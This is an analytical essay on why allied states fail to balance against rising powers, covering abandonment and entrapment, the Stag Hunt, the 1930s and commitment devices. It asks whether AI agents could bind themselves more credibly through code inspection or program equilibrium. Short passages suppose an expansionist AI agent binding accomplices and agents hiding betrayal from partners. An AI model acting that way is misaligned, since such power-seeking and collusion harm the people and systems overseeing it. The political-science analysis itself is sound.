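# Alliance credibility and enforcement among AI agents compared with alliances among states

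## What an alliance is and why allies doubt each other

An alliance is a promise between separate actors to help each other in stated circumstances, usually an attack by a third party. States have made such promises for centuries, often against a neighbour whose power was growing, and political scientists have studied why the promises sometimes come too late or go unfulfilled. It is an open question whether AI agents could combine more dependably than states do against an agent that tried to expand at the others' expense. Because AI agents are programs, they have options that governments lack. One agent might read another's code, make a commitment that its partners can check, or merge its goals with theirs. One view is that these tools would make allies reliable. Another is that AI agents would do no better than states, and a third is that the tools would mainly make betrayal harder to detect.

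### Promises without an enforcer

Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, defines an alliance among states as an institution based on a formal agreement that requires each member to use military force, or refrain from using it, in specified circumstances. This definition includes neutrality and nonaggression pacts, but most people use "alliance" to mean a defence pact, such as NATO. Under Article 5 of NATO's treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each member therefore judges for itself how much help it owes. A coalition is any group acting together against a common opponent, with or without a formal promise.

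When a company breaks a contract, the other side can go to court, and the court can seize assets. States have no authority above them to enforce their agreements, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that a policy that rewards everyone if all cooperate may bring disaster on a state that cooperates alone. States know this and hold back, so they can all end up worse off than necessary, even if all of them are satisfied with existing borders. Jervis also points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a promise that one government makes sincerely may have to be kept by another that never wanted it.

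A state that faces a threatening power can balance against it, by arming or by allying with other states, or it can pass the buck, leaving others to stop the threat. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, give two motives for buck-passing. A state may want to avoid the burden, or it may expect to come out relatively stronger after the other powers have weakened each other by fighting. They take an example from the theorist Kenneth Waltz: when Germany occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was the occasion for Britain to take the lead. According to *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest of John Mearsheimer's work on great powers, Mearsheimer observes that buck-passing is even more common than balancing.

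Buck-passing and distrust can look the same from outside because nobody fights in either case, but they have different causes and remedies. A buck-passing state stays out because it is counting on its neighbour to resist, while a distrustful state stays out because it expects its neighbour not to.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) gives the standard account of distrust between allies. It argues that every ally fears both abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give the promised help when it is needed. Entrapment is being drawn by the alliance into a conflict over an ally's interests that the state does not share. Snyder credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum and adds that reducing the risk of one tends to increase the risk of the other.

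Suppose state A commits itself firmly to state B, with a public treaty, unconditional language and perhaps troops on B's border. B now has less reason to doubt A or seek a separate deal with the enemy, so A is less likely to find itself alone. But B can also be more stubborn or reckless because it expects A's support whatever happens, which could draw A into a conflict. If A hedges instead, B has to behave more carefully but has more reason to look for another protector. Rubin describes an inverse relation between the risks of abandonment and entrapment, in which lowering one automatically raises the other. Snyder's logic alone does not determine how much one risk rises as the other falls in a given alliance.

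Snyder argues that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state bargaining power over its ally, while a firm, explicit one gives it leverage over its adversary. A government therefore has to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its adversary without provoking it, using signals that both may see. Snyder's example is Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, who understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. He could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain. Grey finally warned Germany in 1914 that Britain could not stay neutral, but the warning came too late to affect German decisions. Historians still disagree about whether a clear stance either way would have prevented the war.

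Snyder finds the dilemma more severe in a multipolar system, which has several powers of comparable strength, than in a bipolar system, which has two. Christensen and Snyder's discussion helps explain why. A superpower does not depend on its small allies for survival, so it need not follow them into reckless conflicts, and it cannot leave them to confront the other superpower because they could never face it alone. Allies of roughly equal strength are tempted to do both. At the extreme, they follow one another into war because the defeat of one would endanger the rest, a pattern called chain-ganging that Christensen and Snyder see in 1914.

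Examples of abandonment are easier to find than examples of entrapment, though both are open to dispute. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, reports that much recent scholarship dismisses entrapment because clear cases are hard to find and strong states can protect themselves by narrowing the conditions under which a treaty obliges them to fight. Onea disagrees, citing Britain's path into the Crimean War as a real case. As an example of abandonment, Rubin cites the failure of Russia and four other members of the Collective Security Treaty Organization to give Armenia military help in its 2020 war with Azerbaijan. According to Onea, Russia replied that the treaty covered Armenian territory and the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh. Treaty conditions that protect a state from entrapment can therefore also give it grounds to abandon its ally.

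Snyder leaves out domestic politics and treats each state as a single rational actor. This greatly simplifies how governments work, but it also makes the argument easy to apply to software.

### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and its best-known model of a broken promise is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and fare worse than if both had stayed silent. Game theorists call silence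 "cooperation" and confession "defection".

Mutual confession is a Nash equilibrium (named after the mathematician John Nash), an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The term describes only stability, so players can be stuck in an equilibrium that all of them dislike.

The trap depends on the robbers being unable to make a binding agreement. It is also weaker if they play repeatedly with no fixed end, because each can then punish a defection in a later round. Repetition works poorly for states facing conquest, since a state that falls because its ally deserted it may not survive to punish the ally.

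The Prisoner's Dilemma fits buck-passing well, but it fits distrust among the victims of an open aggressor less well. Snyder acknowledges that the model assumes no state is aggressive but none can be sure of the others, and that once a state is clearly expansionist, an alliance against it is no longer self-defeating in the same way. The Stag Hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, fits that situation better. Hunters who all keep their posts catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Everyone prefers stag, so nobody wants to desert a hunt that will succeed. But a hunter who expects someone else to run should run too, so the game has two equilibria, one where all hunt the stag and one where all chase rabbits.

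The outcome depends on what the hunters believe about each other. Jervis gives several reasons a hunter might expect a companion to give up the better meal: the companion might not understand the situation, might lack self-control, or might suspect that a third hunter is unreliable. Voicing any of these doubts makes the others more nervous and desertion more likely.

### How reliable an ally has to be

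An example with invented numbers shows how confident an actor may need to be in its ally before joining in resistance. Two actors face an expansionist third. Successful joint resistance is worth 10 to each, resisting after the ally deserts is worth −20, and standing aside is worth −2, because the expansionist grows but has not yet attacked the bystander.

| One actor's choice | Ally resists | Ally deserts |
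|---|---|---|
| Resist | 10 | −20 |
| Stand aside | −2 | −2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the ally holds firm. Resisting is then worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20 on average, which exceeds −2, the value of staying out, only when *p* is above 0.6. Staying out is therefore better even when the ally is 55% likely to hold firm.

If there is also a 20% chance that the ally drags its partner into a war of its own, and the partner would lose 15 in that war, the average value of joining falls by 3 and the threshold rises to 70%.

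The same numbers can illustrate Snyder's dilemma. If a vague pact leaves the ally 65% reliable and carries no risk of entrapment, joining is worth −0.5. A firm pact that raises the ally's reliability to 75% but adds the 20% risk of fighting its war is also worth −0.5, so the extra firmness gains nothing. The firm pact would be worth more than the vague one if the risk of entrapment were below 20%, and less if it were above.

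How reliable an ally must be also depends on how bad desertion would be. If resisting alone were worth −10 instead of −20, and entrapment were no concern, an ally would need to be only 40% reliable. Jervis argues that states can risk trusting others if they can survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not.

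All of these cases are Stag Hunts, in which a sufficiently reliable ally makes joining worthwhile. The example becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if an ally fighting alone would do the expansionist so much damage that the bystander came out with 12. Standing aside is then better than resisting, both when the ally is certain to fight (12 against 10) and when it deserts. Trusting the ally to fight therefore gives the bystander no reason to resist. It would have a reason only if the ally's help were conditional, so that the ally fought if and only if the bystander did.

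Players in both games therefore need credible commitment, meaning a promise that others have reason to believe because the player making it cannot break it or would lose too much by breaking it. Each player would gladly give up its power to defect if the others gave up theirs, as Jervis notes, but states lack a dependable way to make this exchange.

### What is different about a program

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions over many steps, with little human direction. Most current agents run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text. Such an agent's behaviour depends mostly on its source code, the instructions that programmers or other AI systems wrote, and on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. Theorists often describe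 an agent more abstractly by its utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent acts to make that number as high as possible on average. The 10, −20 and −2 above are examples of such numbers. Nobody can look inside a language model and find a list of these values, so for today's agents the utility function is an idealisation, and arguments that rely on it apply most directly to agents that do not yet exist.

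Nothing written down determines what a government will do if its ally is attacked six years from now, and the present cabinet doesn't know either, since other people may be in office by then. An AI agent's partner could at least read its code, or run a copy of it through a simulated invasion to see whether it keeps its word. The agent or its owner could also build the promise into the program so that help follows automatically, without a new decision that a nervous leader could get wrong. In a game-theoretic model called program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the others before it acts, which would let agents make their help conditional in the way needed to prevent buck-passing. Agents might even merge by replacing their separate goals with a single goal that combines them, leaving no separate ally that could desert.

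Because of these possibilities, some people expect AI agents to escape a problem that states have not. The possibilities rest on assumptions that can each be disputed, the first being that the program a partner inspects is the one that will be running when an attack comes. Can partners verify what an agent will do? If they can't, do agents keep their promises without enforcement? And if commitments among AI agents do become firmer than those among states, whom does that help, given that an expansionist agent could use the same tools to bind its accomplices?

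## The view that doubt about allies keeps states from balancing

Enforceable promises should help states combine against a threatening power if doubt about one another is what stops them, but may change little if they misjudge the danger or cannot agree at home. So we need to know how much of states' failure to balance distrust can explain before we ask what AI agents could do better.

The argument that distrust prevents balancing starts with timing. A threatened state that balances must immediately spend money, make concessions to old rivals and accept a higher risk of war, but it gets protection only if enough other states do the same. It also risks being abandoned by its allies or entrapped in their wars, while waiting does little immediate harm. Under these conditions, doubt about the others can be enough to make even a bold and far-sighted government wait.

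### Whose promise is in doubt

Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, treat balancing as a commitment problem, in which a bargain would suit both sides but at least one cannot bind itself to keep it. In their argument, the rising state is the one that cannot bind itself. Balancing burdens the states that do it and is unwelcome to the state they aim it at, so both sides would prefer a deal. The rising state would take the limited gain it says it wants and promise never to use its added strength against its neighbours. But an insincere state would make the same promise, and even a sincere government may change its mind or lose office. The neighbours therefore arm or look for allies. Savic and Shirkey conclude that all balancing results from commitment problems of this kind. They argue that if China could irrevocably renounce its claims in the South China Sea,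 Southeast Asian states would have little reason to give up trade with it to balance against it.

States that distrust a rising neighbour therefore have a reason to combine against it, but they also have a reason not to if they distrust one another.

Savic and Shirkey first published the simplest version of their model in *Trust in the Balance* (2009). A challenger decides whether to make some move, such as occupying a strip of territory, and a single threatened state decides whether to respond. The move is worth *v* to the challenger in itself and also shifts relative power in the challenger's favour by *r*. The threatened state responds only when *r* is at least as large as *c*, what it would lose by responding. Its estimate of *r* depends on how aggressive the challenger seems, how close the two states are in power, and how useful the move would be in a later attack.

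Suppose *c* is 4. A single move that shifts power by 6 provokes a response, but three successive moves that each shift it by 3 do not, even though they total 9, as long as the threatened state judges each move separately. Savic and Shirkey expect aggressive challengers to prefer small steps for this reason. They also find that a credible threat to balance deters an aggressive challenger more easily than a moderate one. The aggressive challenger wants only the gain in relative power, which balancing cancels. The moderate challenger also values what it takes for its own sake, and it keeps that even if other states balance.

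In this model, doubt about the challenger's aims leads the threatened state to respond rather than wait, because a cautious state would rather respond unnecessarily than risk failing to respond when it needs to. States have reasons to wait only when several of them are threatened.

### How many allies are enough

In Savic and Shirkey's larger model, *N* states of equal strength decide, over several rounds, whether to balance, and none can reverse the decision. Every state enjoys the common defence whether or not it has joined. The value of that defence is (*n*/*N*)*x*, where *n* is the number of states that have joined and *x* measures the strength of each one's response. The threat is *α*(*β* + *γ*), where *α* is the challenger's aggressiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, *β* is its existing power and *γ* is what its latest move adds. The smallest coalition that offsets the threat is then

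*n* = *Nα*(*β* + *γ*)/*x*.

In an example with four states and a response strength of 0.6, a fully aggressive challenger (*α* = 1) has a power of 0.3, and its latest move adds 0.15. A coalition of three is enough. But if the states know only that the challenger's power is between 0.15 and 0.45, the coalition they need could be as small as two or as large as four.

This is why Savic and Shirkey think that uncertainty about a challenger's strength hinders balancing more than uncertainty about its intentions, contrary to what many scholars of international relations assume. States that know how strong a challenger is can assemble a coalition of the right size and wait for the challenger's intentions to become clear. If they know only that it is hostile, they can't tell how many partners they need or whether balancing would work at all.

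Savic and Shirkey treat doubt about allies as one more source of uncertainty about strength, since a coalition is only as strong as the members that turn up. They discuss this point but don't build it into the mathematics, so their formal results don't establish that distrust of allies stops states from balancing. Simple arithmetic shows how the two doubts compound. Suppose each of three other states is 80% likely to keep its word, independently of the rest. If a coalition of two is enough, a state that joins needs at least one of the three to turn up, and the chance of that is 99%. If the coalition needs three members, the chance is 90%. If it needs all four, the chance is 51%, below the 60% that the earlier example required, so the state should stay out even though its allies are just as reliable as in the other cases.

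A state that is rearming may also put off balancing because it expects to be in a better position in two years. Savic and Shirkey argue that the temptation to leave a threat for later is stronger than the temptation to leave it to another state, known as buck-passing, which many scholars treat as central to failed balancing. On their account, a threatened state is most likely to wait when it cannot tell how large a coalition it needs, doubts that the members will show up, and expects its own position to improve.

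### France and Britain before the Second World War

On 7 March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, a region on the French border that the Treaty of Versailles had closed to them. The head of the French general staff, Maurice Gamelin, told the cabinet that any response would require full mobilisation, and he left the Polish and Czechoslovak armies out of his comparison of forces. The prime minister, Albert Sarraut, rightly doubted that Britain would help. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, mainly wanted to keep France from acting. Belgium had renounced its military agreement with France on 6 March. Poland and Czechoslovakia declared their loyalty and waited for France to act, but it did not.

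Two years later Germany demanded the Sudetenland, where Czechoslovakia had its border fortifications. France was allied with Czechoslovakia, and over the summer of 1938 its foreign minister, Georges Bonnet, looked for support from the United States, Britain, Romania, Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and Poland. Only the Polish foreign minister promised to fight if France did. According to Savic and Shirkey, he did not expect France to fight and planned to use the crisis to take a piece of Czechoslovakia for Poland. The Romanian foreign minister asked how France could defend Romania when it had not defended itself over the Rhineland. Britain offered two divisions and would not promise to introduce conscription. Two of its ministers, Lord Halifax and Lord Stanley, feared above all that France would honour its alliance and compel Britain to follow. France feared abandonment by Britain, which in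 turn feared entrapment by France, and together they pressed Czechoslovakia to give up the territory.

The best evidence that distrust mattered comes from comparing France's decision in 1938 with its decision a year later. Christensen and Snyder point out that Hitler would have needed most of his army in 1938 to overcome Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions, leaving eight German divisions in the west behind a fortified line with 517 bunkers. By September 1939 the Czechoslovak army was gone, Germany had 35 divisions in the west and the line had 11,283 bunkers. Yet France declared war then, after refusing to fight in 1938 when its military position was better. Christensen and Snyder attribute the reversal to Britain, which had by then guaranteed Poland and decided to enlarge its army, so French leaders could expect a British force to arrive within about six months. This fits the view that France had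 been waiting for an ally it could rely on. But Germany had also occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, which changed beliefs about its aims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Britain's commitment.

There were other reasons for inaction in 1938. Neither government thought the Sudetenland was worth a major war, and both overestimated the enemy. Savic and Shirkey set French estimates of German strength beside later figures:

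| German forces in 1938 | French estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 116 | 72 |
| First-line aircraft | 2,760 | 1,669 |
| Share of aircraft of modern design | 85% | 50% |
| Aircraft production per month | 1,000 | 450 |

Each government also tended to compare Germany's forces with its own alone, rather than with the combined forces of France, Britain and Czechoslovakia. Savic and Shirkey leave open whether they did this because each doubted that the other would join, or because leaders were looking for reasons to do nothing. An enforceable promise would have let them add their forces together with confidence, but it wouldn't have corrected the count of German divisions.

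In 1938 Britain declined to promise France support over Czechoslovakia, so there was no British promise to enforce. Enforcement could have helped only if Britain held back because it feared that a limited pledge would grow into an unlimited one. Britain could then have offered a pledge whose limits were as firm as its obligations. The cabinet did have this fear, but it also believed that nobody could save Czechoslovakia. France had promised to defend Czechoslovakia and broke that promise. If some mechanism had forced France to keep its word, France would have gone to war in 1938, and Britain would have faced the choice it was trying to avoid.

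### Patrons that expect desertion

Distrust can also keep states from signing an alliance. Most research on abandonment is about weak states that fear desertion by a strong protector. Yoder and Cohen (2025), in *Fighting to Be Friends*, instead ask why a strong state, the patron, might refuse an alliance to a willing client.

In their model, the patron must make an investment *u* in the alliance, such as weapons, money or bases that it comes to depend on. If the client later honours the alliance, its support improves the patron's position against a rival by *w*. If the client deserts, the patron gets nothing for its investment. When the patron thinks the client will be loyal with probability *q*, the alliance is worth *qw* − *u* on average, so the patron agrees only if *q* is greater than *u*/*w*. If support is worth 5 and the investment is 2, the chance of loyalty must exceed 40%. If the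 investment is 4, the chance must exceed 80%. The client will fight if its own stake in the patron's dispute justifies the effort, and desert if it doesn't.

After the Second World War Australia wanted an American security guarantee, mainly because it feared Japan. The United States wanted to rebuild Japan as a barrier to communism and doubted that Australia shared this aim. William Butterworth, a senior State Department official, also worried that American protection would lead Australia to spend less on its own defence. In January 1951 John Foster Dulles, who was negotiating the peace treaty with Japan, wrote that the United States should not commit itself to a Pacific pact until the other members had agreed to the kind of peace it wanted. Australia accepted a lenient treaty that left Japan largely free to rearm, and the ANZUS alliance with the United States and New Zealand followed within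 the year. Yoder and Cohen interpret the concession as a signal, because a government that feared Japan so much would have agreed only if it took the American cause seriously.

The timing weakens the case. Australian officials dated American reluctance from the end of 1947 to the middle of 1950, when the Korean War began and gave the United States new reasons to want allies in the Pacific. Either growing need or growing trust would have produced the treaty. Yoder and Cohen also conclude from their model that a client may fight its patron's rival partly to prove that it can be trusted. They argue that Mao entered the Korean War partly because American troops near the Chinese border were a threat, and partly to show Stalin that China could be trusted, since Stalin had doubted that it would stand up to the United States.

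Enforceable promises would do more good here than anywhere else in this history. A client that could bind itself would get its alliance without having to make a concession or fight a war to prove its loyalty. If a client refused to bind itself, the patron would learn that it had reason to doubt the client's loyalty. But the promise would have to specify in advance what the client owed, which is hard to do. Kim (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, describes how American clients avoid meeting repeated and costly strategic demands without provoking punishment. A client can do much less than its patron expected without openly breaking a promise.

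States that doubt an ally may still act. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that a weak ally can fear abandonment and entrapment at the same time. In their account, South Korea responded to both fears in three crises between the United States and North Korea by managing the conflict, which meant coordinating with the United States while promoting peaceful alternatives and offering the North inducements to negotiate. Ryu (2025) expects doubts about American guarantees to encourage states such as Poland and South Korea to seek their own nuclear weapons. Since arming is a form of balancing, distrust may be a better explanation for states' failure to join forces than for their failure to resist a threat.

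### Chain gangs and passed bucks

Christensen and Snyder give distrust a much smaller part in their explanation of the 1930s. They begin with a problem in the work of Kenneth Waltz, who held that the number of great powers largely determines how well states balance. Waltz expected both chain-ganging and buck-passing among several powers of similar strength. He expected chain-ganging because no state in such a system can restrain a reckless partner by threatening to stay out of its war. His theory therefore cannot be used to predict which of these opposite mistakes a government is about to make.

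To separate them, Christensen and Snyder add a variable from Jervis, which is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in war. If attackers have it, an ally may fall within weeks and late help is useless, so states commit themselves unconditionally and fight from the first day. If defenders have it, an ally can probably hold out alone, and the aggressor will be exhausted even if it wins, so other states can safely wait. These choices depend on what leaders believe about the advantage, and Christensen and Snyder argue that before both world wars leaders believed almost exactly the wrong thing.

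Before 1914 most European governments expected a short war that the attacker would win. Russia gave France only lukewarm support in a confrontation with Germany over Morocco in 1911, and French leaders concluded that being abandoned by Russia was a worse danger than being dragged into a Russian quarrel in the Balkans. In 1912, when Austria mobilised part of its army during a Balkan crisis, the French defence minister complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia's response was too weak. Russian planners had earlier resisted French requests for a quick offensive, but they came to fear that Germany would rout France and then turn east with its whole army. In August 1914 Russia attacked East Prussia before its own mobilisation was complete and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the Channel, made the most limited commitment.

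By the late 1930s, leaders who remembered the trenches expected the next war to be slow. Stalin assumed that France and Britain could hold out for a long time without Soviet help and that Germany would emerge from the struggle weakened. He was astonished when France collapsed in 1940. Britain planned to contribute as little as possible at first and see whether more was needed. Christensen and Snyder give two likely sources for these beliefs. Leaders learned from the last big war, which was short and decisive for the leaders of 1914 and static for those of the late 1930s. Generals, who tend to prefer attacking, also had much more freedom from civilian control in the earlier period.

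They also reject some simpler explanations. They argue that ideological hostility can't account for the lack of an alliance between France and the Soviet Union, because republican France had allied with the tsar. They also argue that whether a state balances or passes the buck doesn't depend simply on whether it expects to be attacked next or later. Russia in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1939 both had reason to think that Germany would strike France first, but only Russia rushed to help.

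This history fits poorly with the view that distrust causes weak balancing. France feared abandonment after 1911 and held on to Russia more tightly as a result. Stalin stood aside because he was confident that France would fight and hold out. A perfectly enforceable French promise to resist Germany would have given him even more reason to stand aside, unless he had bound himself as well. Enforcement would not have loosened the alliances of 1914 either. The allies did go to war, and stronger guarantees would only have made it harder for any of them to stop. A promise that excluded wars an ally had provoked might have worked better, but someone would have had to decide who had provoked whom, and the powers disagreed about that in 1914.

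Christensen and Snyder acknowledge a weakness in their explanation, which is that some leaders seem to have adopted a belief in strong defences because it justified what they already wanted to do. In 1938 Gamelin told French politicians that attacking Germany's western fortifications would be "a modernized Somme", but he assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint offensive would succeed. Since he gave different audiences different assessments, his view of the defences probably did little to guide him. He may have cared more about whether Britain would join the fight, in which case distrust of allies still mattered. The theory also draws on the same two wars that it is meant to explain, and Savic and Shirkey dispute its reading of one of them. They think Britain and France were putting off the problem to deal with it themselves later.

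### Free-riding

States can pass the buck even when they judge military technology correctly. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated deterrence as a collective good, because an army that discourages an attack on the whole alliance protects every member, including those that paid nothing for it. Each member stops spending when more protection is no longer worth the price to itself, ignoring the benefit to the others. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore predicted that alliances would spend too little in total and that large members would carry more than their share. They found that NATO's larger members did spend a bigger part of their income on defence.

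Savic and Shirkey's formula for the common defence can illustrate this if joining brings a state no private benefit. Suppose there are four states, *x* is 8, and each state that joins loses 3 by doing so. Its joining adds 2 to the defence that every state enjoys, including itself, so it loses more than it gains.

| Number of states that join | Value to each member | Value to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
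| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | – |

If nobody can make a binding agreement, nobody joins and all four states get 0, although they could have had 5 each. A state would stay out even if it knew the other three would join, because it would get 6 by staying out and only 5 by joining. Its reason for staying out is therefore not the fear of desertion that a hunter has in the Stag Hunt.

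An enforceable contract prevents free-riding if all four states sign it, but a state may do better by refusing. Suppose the contract takes effect only with four signatures and one state holds out. The other three can then make a smaller pact, which gives them 3 each instead of nothing and gives the holdout 6. The holdout knows this in advance, so it can refuse without fearing that there will be no defence. To make it sign, the other three would have to commit credibly to mounting no defence without it, which would leave all four undefended if it still refused.

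Buck-passing is less of a problem when every contribution is indispensable. Savic and Shirkey expect less of it when few states are threatened and their combined power is close to the challenger's. But one unreliable member can then ruin the coalition, as in the arithmetic with four allies. A small coalition may therefore have less trouble with free-riding and more with distrust.

### Obstacles at home

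In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), the political scientist Randall Schweller looks for the causes of "underbalancing" within the threatened state. He uses the term for cases in which a state faces a dangerous aggressor that concessions will not satisfy and responds too weakly or not at all.

Schweller stresses political causes. Elites may disagree about whether there is a threat or what to do about it, society may be divided, and a weak government may fear that the cost of arming will drive it from office.

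Savic and Shirkey leave domestic politics out of their models, but it appears often in their history of the 1930s. In 1936 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, feared that acting against Germany would anger working-class voters and help the Labour Party. The French government thought it safest to delay rearmament until after that year's elections. Every war scare set off a financial panic in France, which made it harder to borrow for weapons. In September 1938 three French ministers threatened to resign if the prime minister kept to a hard line.

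Enforceable promises between states would not settle quarrels like these, because a government that cannot agree on a policy cannot sign a treaty that requires it. Once a treaty was signed, enforcement would help by preventing a later government from dropping the commitment. But opponents would also have more reason to block a pledge they could never reverse.

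## How states make alliance promises credible, and how often they keep them

States cannot sue an ally that deserts them, but they can make desertion harmful to the deserter and look for signs in peacetime that an ally means to fight. By recent counts, states kept between half and three quarters of the alliance promises that war tested, a better record than the history of the 1930s suggests. Coalitions of AI agents would have to improve on what states already achieve with these methods.

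### Tying hands and sinking costs

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked how the United States could convince anyone that it would fight a nuclear war for an ally. According to Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025), Schelling answered that a government can remove its own option to back down, or make backing down so damaging to itself that it will not want to.

States most often make an alliance promise credible by signing a treaty in public. If an enemy then attacks the ally and the government stays out, voters or political rivals may punish its leaders for breaking their word, a penalty that political scientists call audience costs. Other governments may also stop believing the state's promises, so a state with more allies has more to lose.

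Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls this tying hands and distinguishes it from sinking costs. Tying hands means creating a penalty that the leader suffers only if they back down, while sinking costs means spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops, that the leader can't recover whatever happens next.

Suppose, for example, that when an attack comes, a government values fighting for its ally at −8 and staying out at −3. A treaty that adds a penalty of 6 for desertion lowers the value of staying out to −9, so the government fights. If it had instead spent 6 beforehand on preparations that made the war no easier, both values would fall by 6, to −14 for fighting and −9 for staying out, and it would still stay out.

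Sunk costs persuade an ally by showing what a government wants. A government that expects to gain 10 from the alliance will spend 6 to secure it, while one that plans to desert and expects to gain only 4 will not. But the spending shows only what the current government wants, and a later one may want something else. A treaty gives later governments some reason to comply, since breaking it would damage their reputation too.

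In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon also concludes that leaders should generally prefer tying hands when they can, even though it limits their later choices and raises the risk of war.

### Troops, joint commands and wording

Stationing troops on an ally's soil both sinks costs and ties hands. The deployment is expensive, and if an attacker kills the troops, their government will find it much harder to stay out. Schelling thought the small American garrison in West Berlin served as a tripwire. It could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have drawn the United States into the war.

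Allies can also put their forces under a joint command, with one headquarters and shared plans. *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo's 2025 dissertation, studies this military integration together with treaty precision, meaning how far a treaty's wording narrows the acceptable interpretations of what each ally owes. A strong state that fears entrapment may want integration without precision. When the United States negotiated a defence treaty with the Philippines in 1951, it wanted a vague promise of support and more control over the forces in the region. The Philippine government feared abandonment and pressed for firmer terms. It obtained a treaty partly by dropping its demand for larger reparations from Japan.

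Precise wording should make a promise more damaging for a state to break, because nobody can pretend that it meant something else. Leppo tested this in a survey experiment with students at the University of Georgia. Students who read about a precise agreement expected a violation to do more damage to a state's reputation, and felt more committed to the alliance. They felt less committed if the weaker ally tried to renegotiate. Because the participants were students, this is only modest evidence about how governments would react. Leppo also found that, since the Second World War, bilateral alliances with more precision and integration were more likely to experience conflict. This could be because states deepen their alliances when they expect a war, or because deeper alliances embolden their members.

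A precise promise can also protect the state that makes it, by limiting the obligation to a particular enemy, region or kind of attack. The United States joined the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization on the condition that it had to act only against communist aggression. Under that treaty, it was therefore not obliged to defend Pakistan when Pakistan and India went to war in 1971.

### Why states leave themselves a way out

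Reiter accepts that at least some of these devices would work if states used them fully, and argues that this is why states avoid them. A promise that a government cannot break may draw it into a war it should have stayed out of, and such a war would be so damaging that leaders prefer to accept slightly less credibility. They tie their hands only in narrow circumstances, and then as loosely as they can. They are more willing to sink costs, which leaves them free to decide later.

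Reiter's evidence comes mainly from the Cold War. Every alliance since 1945 contains language that lets its members argue that they can stay out of a war without violating the treaty. Contrary to Schelling's view, Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe as tripwires. Most American leaders did not believe that an alliance forced them to fight. Lyndon Johnson believed in 1964 that the United States had to defend South Vietnam, but Reiter treats this as an exception.

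A government could also make its promise hard to break by letting a machine carry it out. Reiter finds no state that has tried to gain credibility by giving computers the power to start a war. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system that many writers describe as a doomsday machine, did not give computers that power.

AI agents might be able to build their promises into their programs. This should help if states' promises are weak because governments lack better tools. But if the promises are weak because governments want a way out, agents that face equally costly wars may want one too. Reiter's argument supports the view that governments want a way out, at least from commitments to go to war in the nuclear age. It doesn't show that leaders would still refuse to bind themselves if they could specify every case in which a promise applied, because no treaty has ever let them do that.

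### Protection that makes an ally bolder

Snyder's worry that a firm promise makes an ally reckless is an example of what economists call moral hazard. A driver with good insurance, for instance, may take less care because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, work out when moral hazard does harm and when it helps. They assume that allies always keep their pledges, so their model describes the alliances states would make if enforcement were no problem.

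An alliance can be treated as a mutual insurance contract that fixes how much each side contributes. Some treaties have specified these amounts. In 1656 Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses if an enemy attacked France, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return. In 1893 France pledged 1.3 million troops for a war against Germany, and Russia pledged 700,000 to 800,000.

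In the model, a challenger will have a crisis with one of two states, and neither knows in advance which of them it will be. The challenger can leave things as they are, in which case it gets 0 and the target keeps 1. It can also make a threat. If the target gives in, it hands over a share *x*. If it fights, the challenger wins with probability *p* and pays a cost *k*, so war is worth *p* − *k* to the challenger. War is worth 1 − *p* − *c* + *y* to the target, where *c* is its own cost of fighting, which only the target learns, and *y* is the aid its ally has pledged. The target therefore fights whenever

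*c* < *x* − *p* + *y*.

More aid makes the target willing to fight at a higher cost to itself. Suppose *x* is 0.5, *p* is 0.3, and *c* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

| Aid pledged | Chance that the target fights | Value of a threat to the challenger if war costs it 0.4 | Value of a threat to the challenger if war costs it 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
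| 0.7 | 90% | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 100% | −0.10 | 0.10 |

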